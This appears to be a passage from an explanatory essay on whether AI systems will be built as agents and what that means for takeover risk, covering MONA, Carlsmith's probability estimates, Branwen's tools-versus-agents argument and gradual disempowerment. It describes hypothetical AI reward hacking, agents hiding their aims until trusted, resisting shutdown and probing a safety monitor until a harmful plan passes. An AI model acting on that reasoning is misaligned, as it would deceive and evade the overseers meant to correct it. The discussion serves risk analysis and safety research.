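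This requirement rules out strategies that people cannot understand, including good ones. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who shared the experts' first impression would have given the move a low rating, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

A supervised system can still surpass its overseer. Suppose an expert can say exactly how well things would go if the system took each possible action and the expert then took over. A system that always picks the action the expert rates highest will do at least as well as the expert, and sometimes better. Farquhar and colleagues proved this, and also that perfect approval would lead to perfect performance. Both results assume estimates much more accurate than people can usually give.

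Developers can recover some performance by training the system to optimise a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, this helped when the overseer's estimates were noisy, but optimising too far ahead brought back the cheating. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that fits within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Steps must therefore be small enough for the overseer to evaluate, and more capable systems may need smaller steps.

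Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still catch most cheating by monitoring, and that using MONA was not yet worth the loss of performance.

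## Why developers build agents for tasks that do not need them

Developers who do not want to lose performance by using a method like MONA have a similar reason to prefer agents to more limited systems. In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, later a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested that advanced AI would normally work as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen replied that tools will lose to agents because customers want outcomes rather than advice, and because systems that can choose their own data, computation and experiments will become more capable than systems that can't.

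### Outcomes and advice

Software that delivers the result a customer wants saves them the work of following advice. A driver who asks for directions wants to reach the destination, and an investor who asks which share to buy wants the profit.

Removing human approval also saves time, and the share of time saved grows as the software gets faster. Suppose software takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person shortens the process by a tenth. If faster software needs 54 seconds, removing the person shortens the process by more than half.

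People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Chess has a clear winner, so players could see when human help had become a handicap for chess programs, but a company can't easily tell how many disasters its reviewers have prevented. Knight Capital, a trading firm, suffered heavy losses when its software malfunctioned and people couldn't step in fast enough. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of such disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to persist.

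This pressure gives developers a clearer reason to automate tasks than to build systems that plan. The script that downloaded reports for a Brazilian clinic delivered a result without anyone approving each step, but people had written all the steps. A customer who wants results needs a planner only if nobody can write the steps in advance, or if writing them costs more than letting a model work them out.

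A critic of the essay observed that most software is still passive. Spreadsheets and word processors do nothing until somebody uses them, and no self-directed rivals have replaced them. The critic added that the owner of a trading program wants it to make them money, not to have goals of its own. But a program that plans how to achieve its owner's goal is still an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense. So even if the critic is right, many customers may still want agents, as long as those agents pursue the customers' goals.

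### Choosing what to learn from

Branwen also claims that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a laboratory wants to find an alloy's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. Choosing temperatures at random would take on the order of 1,000 tests. If the laboratory always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests are enough, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In simple problems like this, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples but only log(1/ε) well-chosen ones.

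Some skills are almost impossible to learn from random examples. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip an object, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes. An agent can repeat the movements that come closest to a grip and improve on them. AlphaGo's networks reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman only after playing against themselves.

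Branwen also offers a short proof that agents can do at least as well as tools. An agent can match a tool by only answering questions, and it can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Agents don't always learn this, and those that Kumar and colleagues tested did worse than fixed workflows on most tasks, even with the same tools. Branwen concedes that agents are also harder to build and can need much more computation to train, which the proof leaves out.

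Much of what Branwen counts as agency falls well short of a planner that could seek power. The rule for testing the alloy fits in one line of code. The essay also counts it as a kind of action when a network uses attention to give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. AlphaGo chose its own training games, but the finished program could play only Go. Developers can use active learning to build a system without giving it any wider understanding.

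The claim has held up better for computation. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) says that letting models compute for longer on a task has probably sped up AI progress. Models do this mostly by writing long chains of reasoning, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning. Some now keep improving when given more computation per task than they ever used in training.

### Carlsmith's 80%

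Branwen argues mainly from usefulness, the most important of Carlsmith's three routes to systems with both planning and strategic awareness. Companies and armies want help with goals that depend on understanding who controls what, so they have a reason to pay for both abilities. The second route is through available techniques. Developers might, for example, train general planners in simulated worlds full of other agents and then adapt them to particular jobs. On the third route, the abilities appear as by-products of strong training, much as planning did in the Sokoban agent.

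Carlsmith estimated an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build AI systems that plan, assuming that they become possible and affordable to build by 2070. The estimate includes cases in which planners are the cheapest systems to make.

The other 20% comes mainly from the possibility that combining planning with strategic awareness is not very useful, even for tasks that seem to require both. Collections of specialised systems might perform these tasks instead, or neural networks whose behaviour is no easier to predict if we treat them as planners. Carlsmith expects simpler systems to matter in the economy either way, but in this case they would do nearly all the work.

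He lists other reasons why developers might avoid agents. Specialisation is often more efficient, as it is in factories. Buyers might choose other systems because of the dangers of agents, and some people might hesitate to build systems that could deserve moral concern.

### The comparison with motor cars

One reviewer thought Carlsmith's doubts were too strong and drew an analogy with motor cars. The first steam engines were too heavy and weak to move themselves, so a sceptic could have concluded that engines would be most useful when stationary. The reviewer argued that people could still have been more than 90% confident that self-propelled vehicles would be useful if anyone managed to build them.

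The comparison also gives a reason to expect general agents. A conveyor belt may be the best way to move coal from a mine to a furnace, but a car factory and a road network let people move almost anything almost anywhere. Similarly, a general agent might be worse than a purpose-built tool at most jobs but save developers from building a tool for each one.

A critic replied that hindsight makes the success of cars look more predictable than it was. The critic added that a 20% chance of weak incentives already allows for cases like cars, since it implies that doubts of this strength should be wrong about four technologies out of five. The reviewer largely accepted the second point and said the comparison was meant only to show that such doubts don't rule out confidence above 90%.

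They also disagreed about how far to trust intuitions about what a task requires. The reviewer gave examples of intuitions that had proved right, such as the expectation that self-driving cars would need to recognise images, and suspected that people mostly remember the surprises. The critic answered that people considered chess a central test of intelligence long before they could build good chess programs, so they had not picked it as an example because of any shortcut it later turned out to have.

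The critic is right that one successful technology is weak evidence for estimating a probability. The point about generality is more useful, but it does not imply that agents will take over every job. Cars, for example, became common without replacing conveyor belts, lifts or pipelines.

### Where a model's ability comes from

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he thinks most of their intelligence comes from a part that is not an agent. He compares a text predictor to a forklift, which lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter but has no plans for the load. In his view, people or AI agents can use the predictor's intelligence for their own goals in the same way.

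His main evidence was his estimate that developers used 99.9% of their computation for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a fixed collection of text. A light "adapter" then turned the predictor into a chatbot or an agent. Pretraining can involve trillions of small adjustments, and no system could act and wait for a reward that many times.

This described the models of 2023 well. AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came from training done after pretraining.

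*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) compared models' scores on an index of general capability with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly the raw predictor predicts text.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

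GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four, but o1 and o3 scored higher on capability because of what they learned after pretraining. Post-training is now a substantial part of building a model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) compares the growing cost of complete post-training with the cost of pretraining at the start of 2023.

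Reinforcement learning still builds on prediction, however. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss earned higher rewards from the same amount of reinforcement learning. It also predicts that developers with larger budgets should spend a larger share on reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how OpenAI's chief scientist proposed prediction as a shared measure of progress.

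Barak was therefore right that a model can become very capable without acting, but the share he gave to prediction is out of date. Much of the newer training rewards models for completing tasks. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to leading developers, was working mostly on reinforcement learning by February 2026. A developer who wants the most capable model now gets one with much of an agent's training, even for a job that requires only answers.

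### A narrow task and a general system

In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

Like other work on theorems, the task required no knowledge of power. Finding the proof may well have required planning, but only about which mathematical steps to try. Training on mathematics alone would have covered the theorem's entire subject matter. But Claude is a general model that people also use for writing, programming and business advice, so it has broad knowledge of companies, governments and AI.

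General systems can move into fields where narrow ones already work well, such as protein design. OpenAI showed that its general GPT-6 models could design new proteins.

The general model, trained on far more than biology, took over design work that scientists usually do with specialised models. Specialised biology models were still needed to help supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

Neither case shows that the task needed a general model. Both companies already had one, and using it may have been easier than building a specialised system that could do the whole job.

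### One general model or many narrow ones

Whether a general model is also cheaper depends on how often a company repeats each job. If a narrow system costs $20,000 to build and one cent per use, while an existing general model costs 20 cents per use, the general model is cheaper for up to about 105,000 uses.

| Work in one year | Narrow systems | General model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of job, each done 10,000 times | $2.01 million | $0.2 million |
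| One kind of job, done 100 million times | $1.02 million | $20 million |

These figures are invented, but they show why both kinds of system can remain in use. A general model is better suited to a company with many different small jobs, and a narrow system to one where the same job recurs constantly. A shortage of training data for particular jobs would make narrow systems even more expensive.

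The cost of reaching a given level of ability is falling rapidly, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out, but agents use more computation than chatbots. Blake (2026), *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, cites a McKinsey estimate of 5 to 30 times as much. If prices fell tenfold, an agent at the top of that range would still cost three times as much as a chatbot query does today. Narrow systems would probably become cheaper too, since developers can use general models to help build them.

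General models are therefore likely to be cheaper for a growing number of occasional jobs, while fixed workflows remain cheaper for frequent, predictable ones. A customer who picks a general model gets its knowledge of politics and computer security at no extra cost, whereas removing that knowledge would cost more.

### What companies sell and how much freedom buyers allow

Developers have been open about wanting to sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, collects examples from 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to them, and Google announced agents that could watch a task once and then plan similar ones. The supplement's explanation is that users want agents and investors are excited about them.

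*Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks* (Mills, 2026) reports a projection by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Many of these agents may not plan their own steps, since companies often use the word "agent" for something close to a fixed workflow. Adding an agent to a spreadsheet program also leaves the rest of the program as passive as before.

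Surveys about what agents may do are more informative. EY and Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 business and government leaders, and 41% said that their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). EY adds in its own announcement that 99% had experienced a problem or near miss in the past year that required someone to intervene. EY advises companies on such controls, so it has a commercial interest in showing that companies lack them.

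Many organisations are still cautious about agents. Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, surveyed 1,100 technology workers and found that agent use had risen sharply but most organisations limited the agents' autonomy (Salivio, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, 2026). An IBM survey of 1,667 executives found that agents were acting across workflows at 48% of companies, while 75% of respondents said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 2026).

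Some firms may even be pulling back. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, was 75% in July and 56% in August. Such a large drop in a month may partly reflect who answered, but it does not suggest that buyers want as much autonomy as they can get. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) describes another survey, in which technically skilled respondents were the most pessimistic about autonomous AI.

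This evidence only partly supports Branwen's first claim. Buyers do want agents, but many want them for limited work that a person checks. Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, partly because their value is unclear.

### Limits on agents

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five allied agencies issued guidance on the risks of agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to Mills, its five categories of risk include giving agents too much access and losing track of who is accountable for what they do.

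Developers sometimes hold back too. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September 2026, which its leaders said came at "a real competitive cost". OpenAI's chief scientist has since proposed common limits based partly on how well models predict text. A developer loses less to rivals by staying within a shared limit than by pausing alone.

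Limits on pretraining, which teaches models to predict, could make agents more attractive to developers. Kaplan warns that if developers are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will instead expand reinforcement learning, which teaches models to complete tasks, and that this could be more dangerous.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and controlling agency separately from intelligence. Regulators could then allow a very capable predictor while restricting what people build on it. To enforce this rule, they would need to test more than a system's answers, since a system that only answers questions may still plan how to produce its answers.

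## What the distinction changes in the argument for takeover risk

Limits on agency reduce the risk of takeover only to the extent that takeover depends on agency. Carlsmith's 2021 report divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, which makes it possible to estimate that extent.

### The six premises

The premises describe what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

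| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
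| Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% |

Carlsmith's argument concerns APS systems, which by definition have both planning and strategic awareness. These abilities matter most in his explanation of why a system with faulty objectives would seek power instead of just doing its job badly. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to one town but not to another. This could do serious harm, but engineers can switch the system off and repair it. The system would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or fought attempts to remove it. To do either on purpose, it would have to plan and to understand how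 computers and operators could help or hinder its plan.

A system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not try to stop people from taking that power away. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it threatened everyone.

### What happens if incentives are weak

Multiplying the six probabilities gives

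0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Now suppose that most valuable tasks turn out not to need APS systems, so the chance of strong incentives is 20% instead of 80%. If nothing else changes, the result is

0.65 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3%. What useful work requires could therefore change the estimate by a factor of four.

Both totals are very rough. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. If he still gave strong incentives a probability of 80%, lowering that to 20% would reduce a 10% risk to 2.5%. His figure for feasibility is also out of date, given how fast AI has advanced since 2021. Raising it to 100% gives a total of 7.9% if the probability of strong incentives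 is 80%, and 2.0% if it is 20%.

A more basic objection is that AI could take over even if some of the premises were false. Carlsmith agrees and calls his estimate a lower bound. Researchers might build an APS system out of curiosity, a company might deploy a dangerous one by accident, or a system that falls short of the definition might still seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for such cases. One critic, who would give the incentives premise a probability of 90% or 95%, thinks AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems.

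Critics also distrust long chains of probabilities. People hesitate to put any premise close to 100%, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower overall probability; six premises at 90% each give 53%. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by restating the argument in fewer steps, and the shorter version gives a rough idea of how much risk remains when incentives are weak.

This version of the argument leaves out the incentives premise and puts the chance that safe systems are much harder to build at 35% instead of 40%. The 35% is an average over futures with and without strong incentives. If strong incentives have an 80% chance and the figure is 40% in those futures, it must be 15% in the others, because 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. Futures without strong incentives are therefore safer but still carry some risk.

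If there were an 80% chance that incentives are weak, those futures could add up to 1.9 percentage points to the 1.3%, for a total of 3.2%. This assumes that the later premises are just as likely when incentives are weak, but they are probably less likely, since fewer companies would deploy the systems. Weak incentives would then lower Carlsmith's estimate by somewhere between about two fifths and three quarters.

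### Why a short job gives less reason to seek power

Even if companies build many planners, they may have little to gain from power if their jobs are short. Suppose an agent's only objective is to answer as many customer emails as possible before its job ends. It could spend six hours breaking into other computers and then work twice as fast. In an eight-hour job, it would have only two hours left and would answer four hours' worth of emails instead of eight. In a 30-day job, it would answer 1,428 hours' worth instead of 720.

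The longer job makes the break-in worthwhile only if the agent is likely to avoid being caught. If there is a 60% chance that someone catches the agent and shuts it down before it answers anything, the expected result falls to 571 hours' worth of answered emails, which is worse than answering emails for 30 days without breaking in.

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) separates three conditions that a dangerous AI must meet. It must be able to plan strategically, care about what happens over a long period, and find that seeking power is its best option. He expects developers to build AIs that meet roughly the first two by default, but he is less sure of the last, which depends on how easily an AI could take over and how well people control it. In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he assumes that an AI would attempt a takeover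 only if it saw a realistic chance of success.

People respond to opportunities similarly. Carlsmith notes that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People's apparent lack of interest in power may partly reflect how hard it is to get.

A long horizon also gives an agent a reason to hide its aims. An agent that cares about next year may gain from behaving well until its developers trust it with more access. An agent whose objective ends tonight gains nothing from behaving well to get more access next month. It also has less reason to hold on to power once the job is over.

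### When a limited goal is not enough

A short deadline weakens the incentive to seek power but doesn't remove it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that any goal that takes time to achieve suffers if someone switches the agent off early. An agent with an hour to finish a job has a reason to avoid shutdown during that hour. But this shows only the direction of the incentive, and the agent may care much more about obeying its operators or have no practical way to resist. *The Veto Variable* therefore concedes that the incentive alone isn't enough to predict that an agent will resist. It also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that randomly chosen desires would only bias agents towards certain choices.

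Whether a period counts as short depends on what the agent can do. An hour gives a person little time to take over a computer network, but may be plenty for a fast and skilled AI. Carlsmith warns that a time limit safe for one system may therefore be unsafe for its successor.

An agent can also have a limited goal and still have reason to put unlimited effort into it. For example, an agent that wants the highest possible chance of winning a single chess game can always try to make victory more certain. It might acquire more computers to check its moves, or guard its servers in case someone unplugs them. If it cares about nothing else, raising its chance from 99% to 99.9% may justify a lot of trouble. Developers who want a limited agent therefore have to limit how hard it tries as well as what it tries to achieve.

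There is also commercial pressure to build systems that plan over long periods. People want AI to run factories, manage experiments and win elections, which all take a long time. Systems that plan only over short periods can do parts of this work, but Carlsmith expects competition to push companies towards automating all of it. He also thinks training a system on tasks with many steps is likely to give it long-term objectives by default.

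Narrow skills could also limit takeover risk. An APS system that excels at one kind of medical research but is bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy would have trouble seizing power however far ahead it planned. Carlsmith thinks such a system could be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general one.

### The argument that dangerous plans need no agent

All of this assumes that the danger comes from a system that acts on its own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it can come from any search powerful enough to solve a very hard problem. When Richard Ngo asked him in a 2021 conversation about a planner that only writes plans for people to read, Yudkowsky saw no obvious gain in safety. He argued that if a superintelligence designs microscopic machines, the same DNA sequences reach the laboratory whether the system sends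 them or a person retypes them into an email.

To describe the danger without assuming a mind, he suggested imagining a faulty time machine that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. The device has no thoughts or desires, but its output will kill its builders if killing them would lead to more paperclips.

Ngo proposed a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that a user could describe the real world to it and call that a hypothetical problem. The plan would be just as dangerous to carry out.

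John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument in a paraphrased conversation, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* He imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans near the top involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost everything. Most ways of acquiring resources would also harm people, because human values are complicated and a plan will rarely fit them by chance. An honest oracle asked for a plan that works would therefore tend to return a harmful one, even if it had no goals of its own.

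Reading each plan and rejecting the harmful ones may not be enough, because a reader may not recognise the harm and acceptable plans may be too rare to find this way. If only one working plan in a million were harmless, a reader who spent ten minutes on each would need about 80 years of full-time work to find one.

How rare harmless plans are depends on how the system picks its plans. A language model that imitates human writing favours the sort of plan that people write, such as a proposal for a drug trial, rather than choosing at random from all the plans that would work. The argument that harmless plans are rare applies more strongly to a system whose developers reward it for plans that succeed, because its plans no longer have to resemble human ones. Developers have a reason to train systems this way, since imitating the plans people have already written may not be enough to solve problems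 that people haven't solved, such as curing cancer.

### Testing the argument on chess, mathematics and cancer

Ngo tested Wentworth's argument by replacing the cure for cancer with other goals, such as beating a grandmaster at chess, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The same wording fits every goal, but the conclusion is clearly false for chess. The argument is therefore incomplete without a further reason to think that curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than winning at chess.

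A chess program searches for a plan that achieves something hard, but it is safe because it searches only through legal chess moves, which don't include actions such as bribing the opponent. Some commenters replied that a sufficiently powerful general system would also consider actions outside the game, and might drug a grandmaster if asked to win. Ngo agreed that such a system would be dangerous, but he was asking about the first system able to do each task, and the first programs to beat grandmasters had no representation of what a grandmaster is.

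He also guessed that the argument fails for the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so nobody has to trust a plan or carry one out in the world. That makes the answer safe to use, but it doesn't show that a system could find the proof without the abilities of an agent.

Business is harder to separate from power. One commenter argued that an AI able to build a successful company in a crowded industry would have to outwit its competitors, and that outwitting people in general would then be a small step. Another suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. Ngo accepted the general idea but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at one ten times higher, and nobody in the discussion could say exactly where it begins.

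When a system is asked to cure cancer, the takeover risk depends largely on what its output can directly affect. If it can only specify a mixture of chemicals for a doctor to inject, the mixture could in principle contain tiny robots that seize power and use it to fund cancer research. But that plan needs a huge number of parts to work together, and to find it the system would have to model much of society as well as the patient's body. A more likely bad answer is a mixture that kills both the cancer and the patient, and doctors can check for that in ordinary safety tests.

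Now suppose the system's output is a program that will run on an internet-connected computer. The program can't treat anyone until it has money, a laboratory and people's cooperation. Even a harmless plan must involve gaining some power, so a harmful one is much easier to find. The same goal can therefore be fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on the interface.

A narrow interface leaves much of the work to people. In drug development, for example, they still have to run the trials, win approval and manufacture the drug. That may be acceptable in medicine, where people already do those things. It would be a much bigger drawback in running a company, where most of the work is dealing with the outside world.

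### Systems that understand much and pursue little

More broadly, Ngo hopes that AI will become superhuman at understanding the world before it becomes superhuman at seeking power. Evolution shaped human brains to survive and compete in a harsh environment, and hardly at all to do science. Developers can instead train a system on science or mathematics without rewarding it for influencing anything. Such a system might outperform the best scientists and still be poor at pursuing goals in the world. People could then use it to work out how to make more dangerous systems safe.

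He offered GPT-3 as a sign that an AI can have some of these abilities without others, since it could reason about many subjects but became incoherent in longer texts. Similarly, an AI trained on experiments that last a few hours might analyse the results very well but forget what it was doing if it ran for a month.

Yudkowsky replied that skills are harder to separate than they look. It is hard to train a system to drive red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones, because both tasks use the same skill. He thinks science and the pursuit of power also have a lot in common, since both involve looking for actions with particular consequences, as when a scientist designs an experiment. Evolution selected for humans who could make stone tools and outwit one another, and the resulting abilities turned out to be general enough for building nuclear power stations.

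He made a partial exception for proving theorems. A system might become superhuman at formal proofs by combining very many shallow patterns with search, without learning to pursue goals elsewhere. He said he would turn to that approach at once if a proof could save the world, but he knew of no such theorem, and he thought AI safety research had little in common with proving one.

The two men therefore disagreed less about what is possible than about which tasks matter and what ordinary training produces. Since then, developers have mostly moved away from the conditions Ngo described. They increasingly reward models for completing long tasks, and the models have become much better at keeping to a goal. Today's strongest models are a poor example of systems that understand a lot and pursue little, because their developers have trained them both to understand a lot and to pursue goals, but this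 doesn't show that understanding requires agency.

### How tools can lead to agents

A planner that takes no action itself may still recommend using an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool how best to reach some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anyone the owner could hire, so for many goals the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent and give it the goal. The plan might do this without saying so, for example by having the owner copy the tool's software into another system, or consult the tool so often and follow its advice so faithfully that the tool is in effect in charge.

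Some readers objected that a tool told to make a plan and stop would do exactly that, just as Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to a nearby town. Armstrong answered that stopping after one plan does not limit what the plan contains. He conceded that he had shown this only for simple imagined systems and that it was unclear how far it applied to real ones.

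Part of this dispute matters less now because companies built agents to meet customer demand, without waiting for a tool to suggest running it as an agent. Armstrong's argument still matters for a developer who sells only advice. Even if that developer refuses to build agents, the best advice for its customers may be to build one themselves.

Good tools could also make other people's agents stronger. If excellent forecasting and planning tools already exist when someone builds an agent, the agent can use them from the start. A merely competent agent could use one tool to predict which of its plans would work and another to predict how people would respond. This could shorten the time people have to learn from the mistakes of weak agents, which early writers on AI risk often expected the first agents to be.

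People can use the same tools, but they may gain less from them than agents would. A tool that plans about as well as a person adds little to what people can already do, but it could make an agent that plans badly much more capable. Someone who takes this worry seriously might want developers to build agents sooner, before the tools improve. That would be risky, because it would bring the dangerous systems forward in the hope that they would be weaker.

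In practice, tools and agents have developed together. The same language models serve as both, and Yang and colleagues needed only 5,000 recorded runs to turn a model trained for a fixed pipeline into a working agent. Agents therefore get better planning almost as soon as tools do. The gap would grow if a law held agents back for years while tools kept improving, and then somebody broke the law.

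### Using systems without goals to check agents

The same tools can help people control agents. Carlsmith expects APS systems to exist alongside many non-APS systems, which he thinks may help manage the risk. A predictor could estimate whether an agent's next action would do harm, as in Bengio's proposed guardrail, and other tools could look for weaknesses in computer networks before an agent exploits them. But automation would also help an AI that seized power, because it would find an economy of machines easier to run than one that depends on human workers.

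Whether a tool helps people or the agent depends partly on who can use it. Suppose a monitor blocks 99% of harmful plans and an agent can query it freely. The agent could keep changing a harmful plan until a version passed. If each version had an independent 1% chance of passing, the agent would have about an even chance of getting one through within 69 attempts. A company can make this much harder by hiding the monitor's results from the agent and stopping the job the first time a plan is blocked.

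For such checks to work, developers need to keep some capable systems free of goals even while they build agents. Weak demand for planners would make this easier, because more of the economy's AI would have no reason to help a rogue agent.

### Harms that remain without any planner

Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power themselves, not those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. A person who wants to attack a power station or make a biological weapon already has a goal and can do the planning, so a system that only answers questions may supply everything they lack. Restricting agency would stop such a person from handing the whole job to an AI but not from getting the one answer they need, which is why developers also try to withhold dangerous knowledge.

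People could also lose control of their future without an attack or a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Labour has earned about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms need workers, and because workers spend their wages, firms have a reason to produce what workers want. A government funded by taxes on workers likewise has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

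If AI does most of the work, these ties weaken. Wages fall, so consumers have less influence over what firms produce. A government funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens, and strikes are less effective when machines can replace the strikers. People may still be able to vote, but companies that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each of these changes makes the others harder to resist.

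In a milder version, people stay rich through investments or government payments but gradually lose their say over how the economy develops. In the worst case, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same resources. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

Gradual loss of control does not require a system with strategic awareness. A fixed workflow can replace a clerk who handles insurance claims, and a predictor can take over a manager's choice of suppliers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this loss of control as something that no single agent or event causes. Every system involved might do exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it, and by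 the same reasoning, neither is removing the systems' ability to plan.

A ban on agents would still slow gradual disempowerment, because people would keep the jobs that only AI planners could take over. The more such jobs there are, the more the ban would slow it. If most useful work needs no planner, the risk of takeover is lower, but companies can replace most workers without building one, so the ban would do less to slow gradual disempowerment.

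This scenario is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques such accounts and observes that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. People could also redistribute income or reserve some decisions for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would happen automatically, because firms and countries that kept people in charge might lose to rivals that did not. They also know of no concrete and plausible plan for preventing the scenario.

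Carlsmith worries less about systems that do not seek power because they will not resist correction. In gradual disempowerment, the resistance would come from people and institutions that benefit from the systems. The software running an automated claims office would not resist being switched off, but the office's owners would object, and so might a government that relied on their taxes.
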